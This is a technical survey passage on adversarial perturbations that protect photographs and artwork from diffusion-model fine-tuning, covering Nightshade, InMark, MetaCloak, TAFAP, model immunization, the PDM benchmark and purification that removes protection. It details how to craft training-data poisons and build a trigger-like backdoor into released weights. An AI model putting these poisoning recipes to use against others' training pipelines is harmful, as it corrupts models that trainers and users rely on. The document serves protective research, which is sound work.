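Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth assume that a trainer fine-tunes on a few pictures, most of them perturbed. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the training of the general-purpose model itself, where the perturber controls only a tiny share of the data. Differentiating through that training is infeasible, because training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours and an outsider wouldn't know the rest of the data.

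Nightshade aims to make a model draw the wrong thing for one word, for example a cat when someone asks for a dog. This is feasible because the poison only has to outweigh the clean images of dogs, and even a huge dataset contains relatively few images of any one thing. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million images. Only about 0.1% of the captions contained "dog", and more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions (0.04%).

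They first tried plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each word under attack. Adding 500 mislabelled images made the model draw the wrong thing 82% of the time, according to human judges, and adding 1,000 raised this to 98%. Models already trained on hundreds of millions of images were somewhat harder to poison, but 1,000 mislabelled images still worked more than 90% of the time.

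Anyone can see that a picture of a cat doesn't match a caption about a dog, and an automatic filter can too. Nightshade hides the mismatch with the same kind of feature matching as Glaze. For each poison, it takes three steps:

1. Choose a real picture of a dog whose caption is strongly associated with the word "dog".
2. Ask an image model for "a photo of a cat", and use the result as the target.
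3. Perturb the dog picture, within a perceptual budget, until its features resemble those of the generated cat.

The caption now matches what people see, but the features the diffusion model trains on look more like a cat's. This has roughly the same effect as mislabelling, so an attacker can predict it without differentiating through training.

Nightshade also needs far fewer images than plain mislabelling. With 50 poisons, 70% to 80% of attacks succeeded, and with 200, more than 84% did on all four models tested. Making the poisons with Glaze instead raised the number needed to 800. The paper attributes the difference to consistency. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary widely in their captions, composition and content, so their training gradients partly cancel. Nightshade's captions all focus on the same word, and its targets are all typical pictures of the same animal, so its poisons push the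 weights in much the same direction. ACE relies on the same principle.

The poisons transferred fairly well between models. With 200 poisons, attacks succeeded at least 72% of the time even when the perturber and the trainer used different models. Poisoning "dog" also affected related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so a user could not avoid the problem by rewording the prompt.

These sample counts are easy to misread because three of the four models had already finished their main training. Shan and colleagues poisoned only an update, in which each of these models trained on another 100,000 images. If "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, that update would contain only around 100 clean images captioned as dogs, and 100 poisoned images would equal them in number.

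The model trained from scratch shows more clearly how the attack scales. The number of poisons needed for a 90% success rate grew in proportion to the number of related clean images, and averaged about 2% of it. At that ratio, a word with 2,260 related images would need about 45 poisons, and "dog" in the full LAION-Aesthetic set, with around 600,000 captions, would need about 12,000. One artist could hardly produce that many, but a large group of artists who agreed on a word might. Rarer words, such as the name of a particular character or style, would need far fewer.

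Several groups could also attack different words in the same model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL became worse at drawing everything, including things nobody had targeted. The 25,000 poisoned images were a fifth of the training data in that update, and the other 100,000 images were clean.

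## Perturbing images by accounting for fine-tuning

Anti-DreamBooth and ACE do not account for how changes to the pixels affect fine-tuning. Several other methods try to estimate this effect. They keep different parts of the 2017 calculation, and only TAFAP backpropagates through a series of training steps.

### InMark: the implicit gradient

In 2024, Liu, Sun and Mu, in *Countering Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Influence Watermarks*, went back to the older way of differentiating through training, which uses only the point where training ends. Their method, InMark, relies on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point changed slightly. For a photograph $x$ and fine-tuned weights $\theta^*$, they compute

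$$I(x) = -\big(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta^*;x)\big)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(\theta^*;x)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the noise-prediction loss, averaged over the photographs. This is the term through the weights from the implicit formula, with the loss on the photograph itself as the perturber's goal. InMark therefore keeps the part of the gradient that Anti-DreamBooth leaves out, but computes it without following any training steps.

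The formula assumes that fine-tuning has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. DreamBooth normally stops after about 1,000 steps, so this assumption is doubtful. If training converged exactly on a single photograph, the influence would be zero, but training stops early, and DreamBooth balances several photographs against one another and against its pictures of ordinary people.

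Inverting the Hessian exactly is infeasible for a diffusion model, so InMark uses an approximation. Liu, Sun and Mu still consider the calculation computationally demanding, so they use it only in odd epochs, when they move the pixels according to the sign of $I(x)$. In even epochs, they use the other term of the chain rule, the ordinary fixed-weight gradient, after filtering out its fine detail. The filter splits the gradient into waves and keeps only the longest ones, because image compression mostly discards the shortest. Before each epoch's pixel updates, they train a surrogate on the current photographs.

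They tested it by running DreamBooth on four photographs per person from VGGFace2. Averaged over two prompts, a detector found no face in 48% of the generated pictures, compared with 26% for ASPL, the main Anti-DreamBooth method. The whole advantage came from one prompt, "a photo of" the person, where the figure was 67%, compared with 17% for ASPL. For "a DSLR portrait of" the person, ASPL did slightly better, 34% to 28%. ASPL also made the faces slightly less similar to the real person.

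It is hard to tell how much the influence formula contributed. Restricting ASPL to long waves reduced its no-face rate from 26% to 3%, the same as with no protection, so the filter alone weakens the protection. But the published algorithm does not filter the influence updates, which may help partly by restoring fine detail. In a separate test, Liu, Sun and Mu found that the influence updates raised the total loss during fine-tuning, but they did not report how the generated pictures changed.

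InMark's main claimed advantage is that it survives compression. After JPEG compression, the pictures generated from photographs perturbed with InMark were still ruined, while those from the other methods looked nearly normal. After WebP compression, InMark still distorted the colours. This evidence comes from a few example pictures rather than measurements over many people.

### MetaCloak: one step ahead

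In *MetaCloak*, Liu, Fan and colleagues decided against unrolling a complete DreamBooth run because the record of 1,000 training steps would not fit in the memory of most machines. They instead adapted MetaPoison, which unrolls two steps on each of several surrogates at different stages of training.

They first fine-tune five copies of Stable Diffusion on the clean photographs for different lengths of time. If the longest run takes 1,000 steps, the others stop at 200, 400, 600 and 800. Then they repeat the following round 4,000 times:

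1. Pick one of the five surrogates and copy its weights.
2. Train the copy for one step on randomly transformed versions of the perturbed photographs.
3. Transform the photographs again and measure the copy's noise-prediction loss on them.
4. Train the surrogate itself for one step on the perturbed photographs, so that it gradually learns from them too.
5. Change the pixels to raise the measured loss, and clip the changes to a budget of 11/255.

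The transformations include blurring, flipping, cropping and resizing, which a trainer might also apply. The whole procedure takes about three GPU-hours for one person's photographs.

This looks like back-gradient poisoning with a one-step unroll, but Liu, Fan and colleagues use a *first-order approximation*, which ignores second derivatives. With learning rate $\beta$, the copy's weights after its training step are

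$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}(\theta;\,x+\delta)$$

and their derivative with respect to the pixels contains nothing except a second derivative, $-\beta\,\nabla_\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DB}}$. Ignoring second derivatives therefore removes the whole term through the weights. MetaCloak keeps the simulated training from the 2017 attack and drops the backward pass. Its pixel updates use the same direct term as ASPL's, evaluated at weights that have just taken a step on the perturbed photographs.

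MetaPoison could not use this shortcut because it measures its outer loss on an unaltered target image, so the gradient would be zero without second derivatives. MetaCloak still has a gradient without them only because it measures its outer loss on the perturbed photographs.

The one-pixel generator from the previous section shows the effect of this choice of loss. Its weight starts at 0, the photograph has brightness 1, and one training step moves the weight halfway, to 0.5. With the weight held fixed, the slope of the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x')^2$ with respect to the photograph's brightness $x'$ is 0.5, so the perturber brightens the photograph. Including the weight's response to the pixel halves the slope to 0.25, but the slope is still positive, so the perturber still brightens the photograph. If the perturber keeps this response but measures the loss on the clean photograph, the slope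 is $-0.25$, and the perturber correctly darkens the photograph. In this example, restoring the missing derivative would not help unless the perturber also changed the outer loss.

MetaCloak still did well in tests where the trainer blurred and otherwise transformed the photographs before fine-tuning. The table shows results for VGGFace2 with each part of the method switched on or off. The face score is the detector's average confidence that a picture contains a face. Lower values in both columns mean better protection.

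| Protection | Face score | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| ASPL | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Surrogates and look-ahead only | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Random transformations only | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Full MetaCloak | 0.43 | −0.15 |

The random transformations accounted for most of the fall in the face score. The group of surrogates and the extra training step had a modest effect on that score, but they affected similarity about as much as the transformations did. On CelebA-HQ, the full method reduced the face score to 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the best earlier method.

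Besides preparing the perturbation for blurring, the transformations may help it withstand fine-tuning. Park and colleagues, whose method also processes images at random while optimising them, suspect that this random processing keeps a perturbation effective as the trainer's weights move away from the surrogate's. If so, some of MetaCloak's resistance to fine-tuning may come from random blurring rather than from its simulated training.

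When the trainer used the photographs as they were, MetaCloak's advantage was less consistent. On VGGFace2, MetaCloak had a lower face score than ASPL (0.30 against 0.34), but ASPL reduced similarity to the person further (−0.34 against −0.05). On CelebA-HQ, MetaCloak was clearly better on both measures.

Liu, Fan and colleagues also uploaded photographs to Replicate, a commercial service that runs DreamBooth without revealing how it prepares the images. The face score fell from 99% to 22% with full fine-tuning, but much less with LoRA. They suggest that LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, is less likely to overfit to the perturbation.

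Some kinds of purification undid most of the protection. Shrinking the photographs to a quarter of their size and enlarging them with a super-resolution model raised the face score from 0.30 to 0.88, almost the level for unprotected photographs. JPEG compression raised it to 0.50. A successor, *MetaCloak-JPEG*, includes JPEG compression in the optimisation. JPEG rounds numbers, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient through the compression step would also be zero almost everywhere. The method instead treats the slope as 1 during the backward pass, which is called a straight-through estimator.

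### TAFAP: matching a path through the weights

*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, by Lee, Koo and colleagues, comes closest to the 2017 calculation. Its method, TAFAP, is meant to make a model trained on one person's photographs learn a different person's face. An earlier method, Targeted ASPL, had the same aim but failed.

The idea comes from dataset distillation, in which a small set of artificial training images is meant to replace a large real one. One way to create the artificial images is to require that a model's weights follow nearly the same path when it trains on either set. TAFAP applies this requirement to existing photographs and allows only small changes to their pixels.

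The perturber first fine-tunes a model on the *target* person's photographs and saves the weights after every step. The perturber then updates the protected photographs 2,000 times. For each update:

1. Pick a random point $i$ on the saved path and load its weights, $W_i^{\text{tgt}}$.
2. Train from there for eight steps on the perturbed photographs, which gives weights $W_{i+8}^{\text{prot}}$.
3. Compare these with the weights that the target's own training had reached eight steps later, $W_{i+8}^{\text{tgt}}$.
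4. Differentiate the distance between them back through all eight steps to the pixels, move each pixel according to the sign of its slope, and clip to the budget.

The distance is

$$L = \frac{\big\|W_{i+8}^{\text{prot}} - W_{i+8}^{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2^2}{\big\|W_{i+8}^{\text{tgt}} - W_i^{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2^2}$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and eight steps of the target's training move them from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$. If the perturbed photographs move them to $(3,1)$ instead, the squared distance from the target's endpoint is 9 and the target's squared movement is 25, so $L = 0.36$. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the weights don't move. Dividing by the target's squared movement puts early and late parts of the path on the same scale, even if the weights move much faster in one than in the other.

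The photographs do not appear in this formula, so the whole gradient passes through the weights. For plain gradient descent, the backward recursion is the same as in the 2017 attack, except that it starts from the gradient of the new distance:

$$s_8 = \frac{2\,\big(W_{i+8}^{\text{prot}} - W_{i+8}^{\text{tgt}}\big)}{\big\|W_{i+8}^{\text{tgt}} - W_i^{\text{tgt}}\big\|_2^2}$$

TAFAP therefore keeps the second derivatives that MetaCloak drops. It does not reverse training to recover earlier weights, because ordinary backpropagation stores what it needs from the eight steps. With one step instead of eight, the method would amount to matching the training gradients of the two sets of photographs, much as Geiping and colleagues did for classifiers, except that it would match the gradients' lengths as well as their directions.

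### Why TAFAP uses LoRA and a larger loss

LoRA makes the saved path small. Each set of LoRA weights takes about 3 megabytes, or 6 with the optimiser's running averages. Lee, Koo and colleagues recorded three paths and used the first 600 steps of each, which comes to about 11 gigabytes. Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so saving all of them at the same 1,800 points would take more than six terabytes.

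The backward pass also takes less memory because the original weights stay frozen. The eight simulated steps can share one copy of them, and the recursion only has to track the LoRA weights. The computer still has to store intermediate results from eight passes through the full network. Lee, Koo and colleagues kept these results small by using 256-by-256 photographs and training on one at a time, and the method ran on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

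They also multiply the loss by 100 before the backward pass. A gradient can shrink as it passes through many layers and several training steps, and if it becomes too small for the computer's number format, it turns into zero. The pixel update uses only the sign of each gradient, so a gradient of zero gives no direction in which to move the pixel. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes every gradient 100 times larger during the backward pass and doesn't otherwise change the update, because the signs stay the same.

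The factor of 100 is a precaution rather than an essential part of the method. The frozen weights use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory by keeping fewer significant digits but covers almost the same range of sizes as 32-bit numbers. Multiplying by 100 would keep slopes from being rounded to zero only if they were already close to the bottom of that range, around $10^{-38}$.

### How well TAFAP works

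Lee, Koo and colleagues used about 12 photographs of each person, a budget of 12.75/255, and DreamBooth with LoRA for 1,000 steps. They measured how similar the generated faces were to the protected person and to the target:

| Method | Similarity to protected person | Similarity to target | No face found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.536 | 0.042 | 0% |
| Targeted ASPL | 0.226 | 0.147 | 13.4% |
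| Mist | 0.368 | 0.108 | 1.4% |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 | 1.9% |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 | 0% |

An unprotected model scores 0.536 against the person it was trained on, so 0.393 is about three-quarters of the similarity we might expect from training on the target's own photographs. The faces also look normal. The detector found a face in every picture, and the quality score was about as high as without protection. Targeted ASPL reduced similarity to the protected person almost as much, but mainly by distorting the face. In some cases TAFAP blended the two people instead of replacing one with the other.

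The comparison favours TAFAP in one respect. Lee, Koo and colleagues gave Mist and ACE photographs of a person as targets, instead of the chaotic patterns these methods normally use, and kept only the targeted part of each method's loss. This is a fair test of redirection, but it gives little evidence of how well Mist and ACE protect people when used as intended. TAFAP can also work with a chaotic target. When the researchers used Mist's pattern as TAFAP's target, the generated pictures clearly reproduced it.

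A believable picture of somebody else can be better or worse protection than a ruined one, depending on the perturber's aim. Lee, Koo and colleagues argue that a recognisable target lets people verify that the protection worked and trace who used their photographs. But the target needs to be someone who doesn't mind appearing in whatever the trainer generates.

Processing the photographs before training weakened the redirection considerably:

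| Processing | Similarity to protected person | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.393 |
| Blur, 3-pixel kernel | 0.207 | 0.353 |
| Blur, 5-pixel kernel | 0.324 | 0.246 |
| Blur, 7-pixel kernel | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Blur, 9-pixel kernel | 0.496 | 0.157 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.297 | 0.246 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.372 | 0.186 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.426 | 0.171 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 0.374 | 0.105 |
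| Shrunk to half size and restored | 0.496 | 0.228 |
| Enlarged to double size and restored | 0.389 | 0.304 |

Lee, Koo and colleagues conclude that the protection stays effective in practice, since every row is better than the unprotected scores of 0.536 and 0.042. That is generous, because a 7-pixel blur brings similarity to the protected person back to 0.484, most of the way to the unprotected level. The unprotected photographs were not blurred or compressed, so some of the remaining difference may come from the processing rather than the protection. That could explain why similarity falls again at JPEG quality 10, where compression damages the face badly. Adding random transformations to TAFAP's optimisation, as MetaCloak does, would be an obvious next step.

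Perturbations made for LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still altered the person's face when the trainer used full fine-tuning or switched to version 2.1. However, the evidence is limited to example pictures, some of which resembled the target more closely than others.

TAFAP also controls the training path less completely than the paper suggests. Each simulated run starts exactly on the target's path and lasts eight steps. A real trainer starts at the original model and takes 1,000 steps on the perturbed photographs without being put back on the path. If each eight-step stretch leaves a small error, the errors can add up and move the weights to values for which the perturber never optimised the pixels. The similarity scores show that enough of the effect survives, at least when the trainer's settings match the perturber's.

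### Changing the model instead of the photographs

A company that releases an image generator could build protection into the model itself. This is also a bilevel problem, in which the company optimises the released weights instead of pixels so that the model still behaves well after someone else fine-tunes it.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder so that a photograph with a faint Mist perturbation comes out as a high-contrast pattern, while ordinary photographs come out as usual. In effect, this is a backdoor that benefits the person who published the photograph. The perturbation can be very weak, with a budget of 2/255, because it only has to trigger a response the provider has already trained into the model.

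Someone who has the weights can remove this response with further training. The attack Kang and colleagues consider fine-tunes the encoder to turn protected photographs back into clean ones. To resist it, they simulate an attack during training, measure how much protection is left, and change the released weights to preserve more of it. Each simulated attack has only three or five steps, but once per epoch they run an attack over the whole training set, record how far it moved the weights, and start the short simulations from there.

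Like MetaCloak, they use a first-order approximation instead of differentiating through the simulated attack. For a perturber who changes pixels, this approximation removes the entire effect of training, but here it is much less damaging. The attack starts from the released weights, so the exact derivative of the attacked weights with respect to them is a product of the recursion's factors, $I - \eta\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$. The approximation replaces each factor with $I$, so the gradient measured after the attack applies directly to the released weights. This may be reasonably accurate when the learning rate is small and the attack takes few steps.

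Kang and colleagues edited protected and clean versions of the same painting and used LPIPS to measure the difference between the results. A larger difference means stronger protection. With the original model, the difference was 0.225.

| Provider's training | Before attack | After 20 attack epochs | Fidelity on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
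| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

One epoch of the attack removed the protection when the long simulation was left out. With the simulation, most of the protection lasted for all 20 epochs, although a repeat run kept only 0.495. The protection also makes ordinary images come out less faithfully for everyone who uses the model. The fall from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels means that the squared error on clean images more than tripled.

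The tests involved image editing rather than DreamBooth, and included no attack designed to beat the defence. The defence also fails if the attacker has the original encoder and decoder, because swapping them back in would remove the protection without any training. Kang and colleagues describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, had earlier used a similar approach against personalisation. They copy the model, personalise the copy on photographs of the person to be protected, and compute the gradient of a protective loss after every step. They then apply the sum of these gradients to the model they plan to release. Each gradient is computed at the copy's current weights, so this method also avoids differentiating through the updates. Unlike perturbing photographs, it still works if the trainer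 finds clean ones. However, the provider needs photographs of everyone who wants protection, and the trainer can use another model.

Other providers' methods aim to stop models from relearning harmful content. *GIFT* (2025) and *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) both treat this as a bilevel problem, and the second backpropagates through a step that merges several sets of weights into one. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) that such protection often weakens substantially when the real fine-tuning differs from the simulated fine-tuning, for example in learning rate.

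### Differentiating through a complete run

No image-protection method seems to have reversed or replayed a complete diffusion fine-tuning run. Methods that adapt back-gradient poisoning to diffusion models have so far used short unrolls, with one step in MetaCloak and eight in TAFAP. Only TAFAP differentiates through the unrolled steps.

Short simulations can miss most of what fine-tuning does. Kang and colleagues found that five simulated steps moved the weights only 4% as far as ten epochs of the real attack, and an epoch-long simulation moved them 59% as far. Both they and TAFAP start some simulations from later weights, which lets a short simulation sample the later stages of training. But this still leaves out how earlier stages affect later ones. For example, TAFAP's gradient omits how a pixel's effect on step 100 changes what the model learns at step 500.

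Memory is no longer the main obstacle, at least with LoRA. At 6 megabytes per state, a perturber could store all 1,000 steps of a fine-tuning run in 6 gigabytes, without the 2017 reversal or REPLAY's checkpoints. The perturber could recompute the intermediate results within each step as the backward pass reaches it. Even full fine-tuning looks possible. With ten segments per level, REPLAY would store about 30 states, which would take roughly 100 gigabytes for the weights, plus space for the optimiser's averages. Engstrom and colleagues have already differentiated through the training of models larger than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

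Computation is a bigger problem. Running 1,000 training steps and differentiating through them takes about as much work as 4,000 to 5,000 ordinary steps. Updating the pixels 2,000 times, as in TAFAP, would therefore take as much work as 8 to 10 million ordinary steps. At DreamBooth's speed of about five minutes per 1,000 steps on an A100, this would take about a month for one person's photographs. If each update differentiated through only eight steps, 2,000 updates would take about six hours.

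With a more accurate gradient, the attack might need fewer updates, but the gradient might also be useless, as REPLAY's gradients often were for standard classifier training. DreamBooth adds another difficulty because it draws new random noise at every step, and the real trainer won't draw the same noise.

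## Strength, cost and durability of protective perturbations

A month of computation to protect one person's photographs would make sense only if simulating the trainer's fine-tuning worked much better than ignoring it. In November 2026, Park and colleagues ran ten protection methods under the same conditions. Some of these methods do not account for fine-tuning at all, while MetaCloak, the slowest, simulates it at length.

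### Ten methods in one test

The test used 20 people from CelebA-HQ, with four photographs each and a budget of 12/255. For each person, the trainer fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA for 300 steps on the four protected photographs and then generated 16 pictures. Park and colleagues scored these pictures with

$$S = (1 - f)\times s$$

where $f$ is the share of pictures in which a detector finds no face, and $s$ is the average similarity between the detected faces and the person's clean photographs. They average this *face score* over the 20 people, and a lower score means better protection. A model that draws a good likeness half the time and no face otherwise gets the same score as one that always draws a face with half the similarity.

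| Method | Seconds per image | No face found | Similarity | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 2.5% | 0.454 | 0.443 |
| PhotoGuard | 4 | 15.9% | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| Mist | 11 | 13.4% | 0.177 | 0.152 |
| ACE | 34 | 13.8% | 0.214 | 0.185 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92 | 5.0% | 0.325 | 0.311 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 | 3.4% | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| AdvDM | 11 | 0.3% | 0.346 | 0.345 |
| PDM | 1 | 39.4% | 0.106 | 0.061 |

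PDM ("protective diffusion model") is the paper's own method. The other three methods scored between 0.346 and 0.498. The worst was a version of SDS that lowers the noise-prediction loss instead of raising it. It made the people slightly more recognisable than they were without protection.

The times are for a single photograph on one consumer graphics card and include any preparation for a new person. MetaCloak's preparation takes about 1,080 seconds and each photograph takes another 585, so an album of four takes 57 minutes. PDM takes about four seconds for the same album.

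PDM's perturbations were also the most visible on faces, with an LPIPS score of 0.244, just above MetaCloak's 0.240. When Park and colleagues weakened PDM's perturbations until their LPIPS score was 0.191, lower than for every other method except SDS, the face score rose only to 0.084. PDM also did best on paintings by 20 artists, where it cut similarity to the artist's style from 0.379 to 0.156, compared with 0.254 for PhotoGuard and 0.330 for MetaCloak.

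### Pushing the error in one direction

PDM owes most of its strength to a new objective, which starts from the error in the network's noise prediction:

$$r = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon$$

Park and colleagues call $r$ the denoising residual. The trainer's loss on a photograph is $\|r\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $2J^\top r$, where $J$ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights. $J$ depends on whether the trainer uses LoRA or full fine-tuning, but $r$ at the original weights does not. This makes $r$ a sensible target when the perturber doesn't know which method the trainer will use.

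They accept the explanation behind ACE, that photographs do most damage when they all give the network the same error. To choose that error, they take one target picture, compute its residual with the original model, and average the result over many noise levels and noise samples. This gives a fixed direction $r_t$. For each photograph, PGD then raises the component of its residual $r_p$ along that direction:

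$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{\langle r_p, r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}$$

Making $r_p$ equal to $r_t$ by minimising the squared distance between them would also reward shrinking any part of the residual that points in a different direction from $r_t$, which makes the photograph easier to learn from. Suppose the residual has two components, with $r_t = (3, 0)$ and $r_p = (0, 5)$, and that one perturbation would change $r_p$ to $(1, 3)$ and another to $(2, 5)$. The squared distances to $r_t$ are then 13 and 26, so exact matching selects the first, which lowers the trainer's loss from 25 to 10. The new objective selects the second, which moves $r_p$ twice as far in the target direction and raises the loss to 29.

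Park and colleagues tested the choice of direction and the choice of rule separately, on ten of the people and with the same PGD loop:

| Objective | Size of residual | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Enlarge the residual in any direction | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Match ACE's pattern exactly | 48.5 | 0.255 |
| Push towards ACE's pattern | 51.4 | 0.247 |
| Match the target residual exactly | 33.2 | 0.360 |
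| Push along the target residual | 52.1 | 0.069 |

Enlarging the residual in any direction, as AdvDM does, produced the largest errors before fine-tuning but protected people poorly. Exact matching shrank the residual, as expected from the example. With the new objective, the residual on the protected photographs still pointed partly along $r_t$ after fine-tuning (a cosine of 0.37), so training had not removed the error. The reason the residual of a target picture works so much better than the pattern ACE uses is less clear, since both give every photograph a common direction.

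### Training a generator of perturbations

Running PGD on this objective takes about ten seconds per photograph. To make protection faster, Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to produce the perturbations directly:

1. They ran PGD on 5,000 faces and 5,000 artworks, varying the number and size of the steps, and stored the resulting perturbations.
2. They trained a network with 36 million weights to generate such a perturbation from a clean picture, starting from noise and refining it over many steps.
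3. They trained it further on the objective itself, after randomly compressing, resizing or adding noise to the protected picture, or leaving it alone.

The last stage ran into a familiar problem, because differentiating through all 50 refinement steps took too much memory. They instead picked two steps at random in each round and differentiated through each one separately. (These are steps in generating a perturbation, not steps in the trainer's fine-tuning.)

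On ten people, the finished generator scored 0.070, and PGD with the same objective scored 0.069. The strength therefore comes from the objective, and the generator mainly adds speed. Preparing the data and training the generator took about 34 GPU-hours. The generator saves roughly nine seconds per photograph, so it makes up that time after about 13,000 photographs, which is a lot for one person but not for a website that protects its users' uploads.

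### What simulated fine-tuning added

Simulating fine-tuning brought no advantage in this comparison. PhotoGuard's encoder attack does not simulate it, yet its face score was less than half of MetaCloak's, and it ran almost 400 times as fast. PDM's objective also keeps the surrogate's original weights fixed.

But none of the ten methods differentiates through fine-tuning. The test did not include InMark and TAFAP, which keep derivatives through the weights. The comparison is therefore evidence against simulating training and dropping the derivative, as MetaCloak does, but it provides little evidence about using the full gradient.

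The trainer's settings probably also favoured methods that ignore fine-tuning. A short LoRA run with few adjustable weights may leave the model close to where it started, so a surrogate with the original weights is a reasonable approximation. The encoder doesn't change at all. Under Anti-DreamBooth's main method, the detector found no face in 5% of the pictures here, compared with 31% of the CelebA-HQ pictures in Van Le and colleagues' test, where DreamBooth ran for 1,000 steps.

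Park and colleagues were also testing their own method against its rivals. For the methods that optimise each image, they started from the official code but changed every budget to 12/255 and every surrogate to Stable Diffusion 1.5. ACE's developers had used 4/255, and Anti-DreamBooth's scripts use Stable Diffusion 2.1. Using the same budget and the right surrogate for every method is reasonable, but the methods' other settings may not have suited the new values.

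Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods on 50 people and 50 artists and found no overall winner. They ran DreamBooth on four protected images for each person or artist, at several budgets. One of their measures was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and rises as the generated ones get worse. On faces, MetaCloak had the highest FID, 381, compared with 363 for PhotoGuard and 200 without protection. Park and colleagues found a higher FID for PhotoGuard (177) than for MetaCloak (122), compared with 81 without protection. SDS was among the most damaging methods in the 2025 study but had no useful effect on faces in the 2026 one, although the two groups may have used different versions of it.

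Some of this disagreement comes from the measures. Ye and colleagues used several automatic scores of picture quality, which gave conflicting results. Pictures made under Anti-DreamBooth's main method scored as slightly cleaner than unprotected ones on BRISQUE but as ruined on LIQE. None of the scores measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real person, and a badly distorted portrait can still be recognisable. The ranking of methods also changed with the perturbation budget. SimAC, which concentrates on particular noise levels and image frequencies, did the most damage at 4/255, while MetaCloak did the most at 16/255 on most measures.

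The order changes again in a third comparison, *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which ran DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a budget of 7/255. On CelebA-HQ, similarity to the real person was 0.580 without protection, 0.516 under Mist and 0.452 under Anti-DreamBooth. Anti-DreamBooth therefore protected better here, whereas Mist did far better in the 2026 test. A perturber who doesn't know the trainer's model and settings should not put much weight on any one of these rankings, though PDM's lead in its own test may be too large for different settings to explain fully.

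### Compression, blurring and regeneration

All of these scores apply when the trainer uses the protected photographs as they are. Park and colleagues also processed the photographs of ten people before fine-tuning. The table gives the face score after each kind of processing, and the first column of scores is for unprotected photographs.

| Processing | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
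|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Generative upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Regeneration with FLUX.1 | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

Compressing the photographs, which many websites do automatically, removes PhotoGuard's advantage over MetaCloak. MetaCloak is optimised for transformed images, and its modest protection survives JPEG compression and blurring almost intact, so the main comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaCloak. Still, PDM did better after every kind of light processing, including WebP and blur, which its training had not covered. A version of PDM trained without random processing was weaker against JPEG compression, at 0.209,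 and even on untouched photographs, at 0.100.

No protective perturbation survived generative upscaling, in which an image model redraws the photograph at a higher resolution and loses the small pixel changes. Regeneration with FLUX.1, a large image generator, also removed nearly all the protection.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues had already found this with human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They protected the work of five historical and five living artists with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at their strongest settings. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist, either unprocessed or treated with one of four purification methods, and generated pictures from ten prompts. Five people compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. The judges should prefer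 the result from protected work about 50% of the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

After generative upscaling, the median preference rate was above 40% for each of the three tools. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). This matters because Glaze's developers had criticised an earlier purification method, IMPRESS, for working poorly on artists the model didn't already know. They had also objected that its evaluation relied on automatic measures, which is one reason this study used human judges.

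Glaze was weak even without purification. Judges preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected work 30% of the time, while Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. They traced the gap to small differences in software, models and settings between the two fine-tuning scripts, so a trainer could defeat much of the protection by accident.

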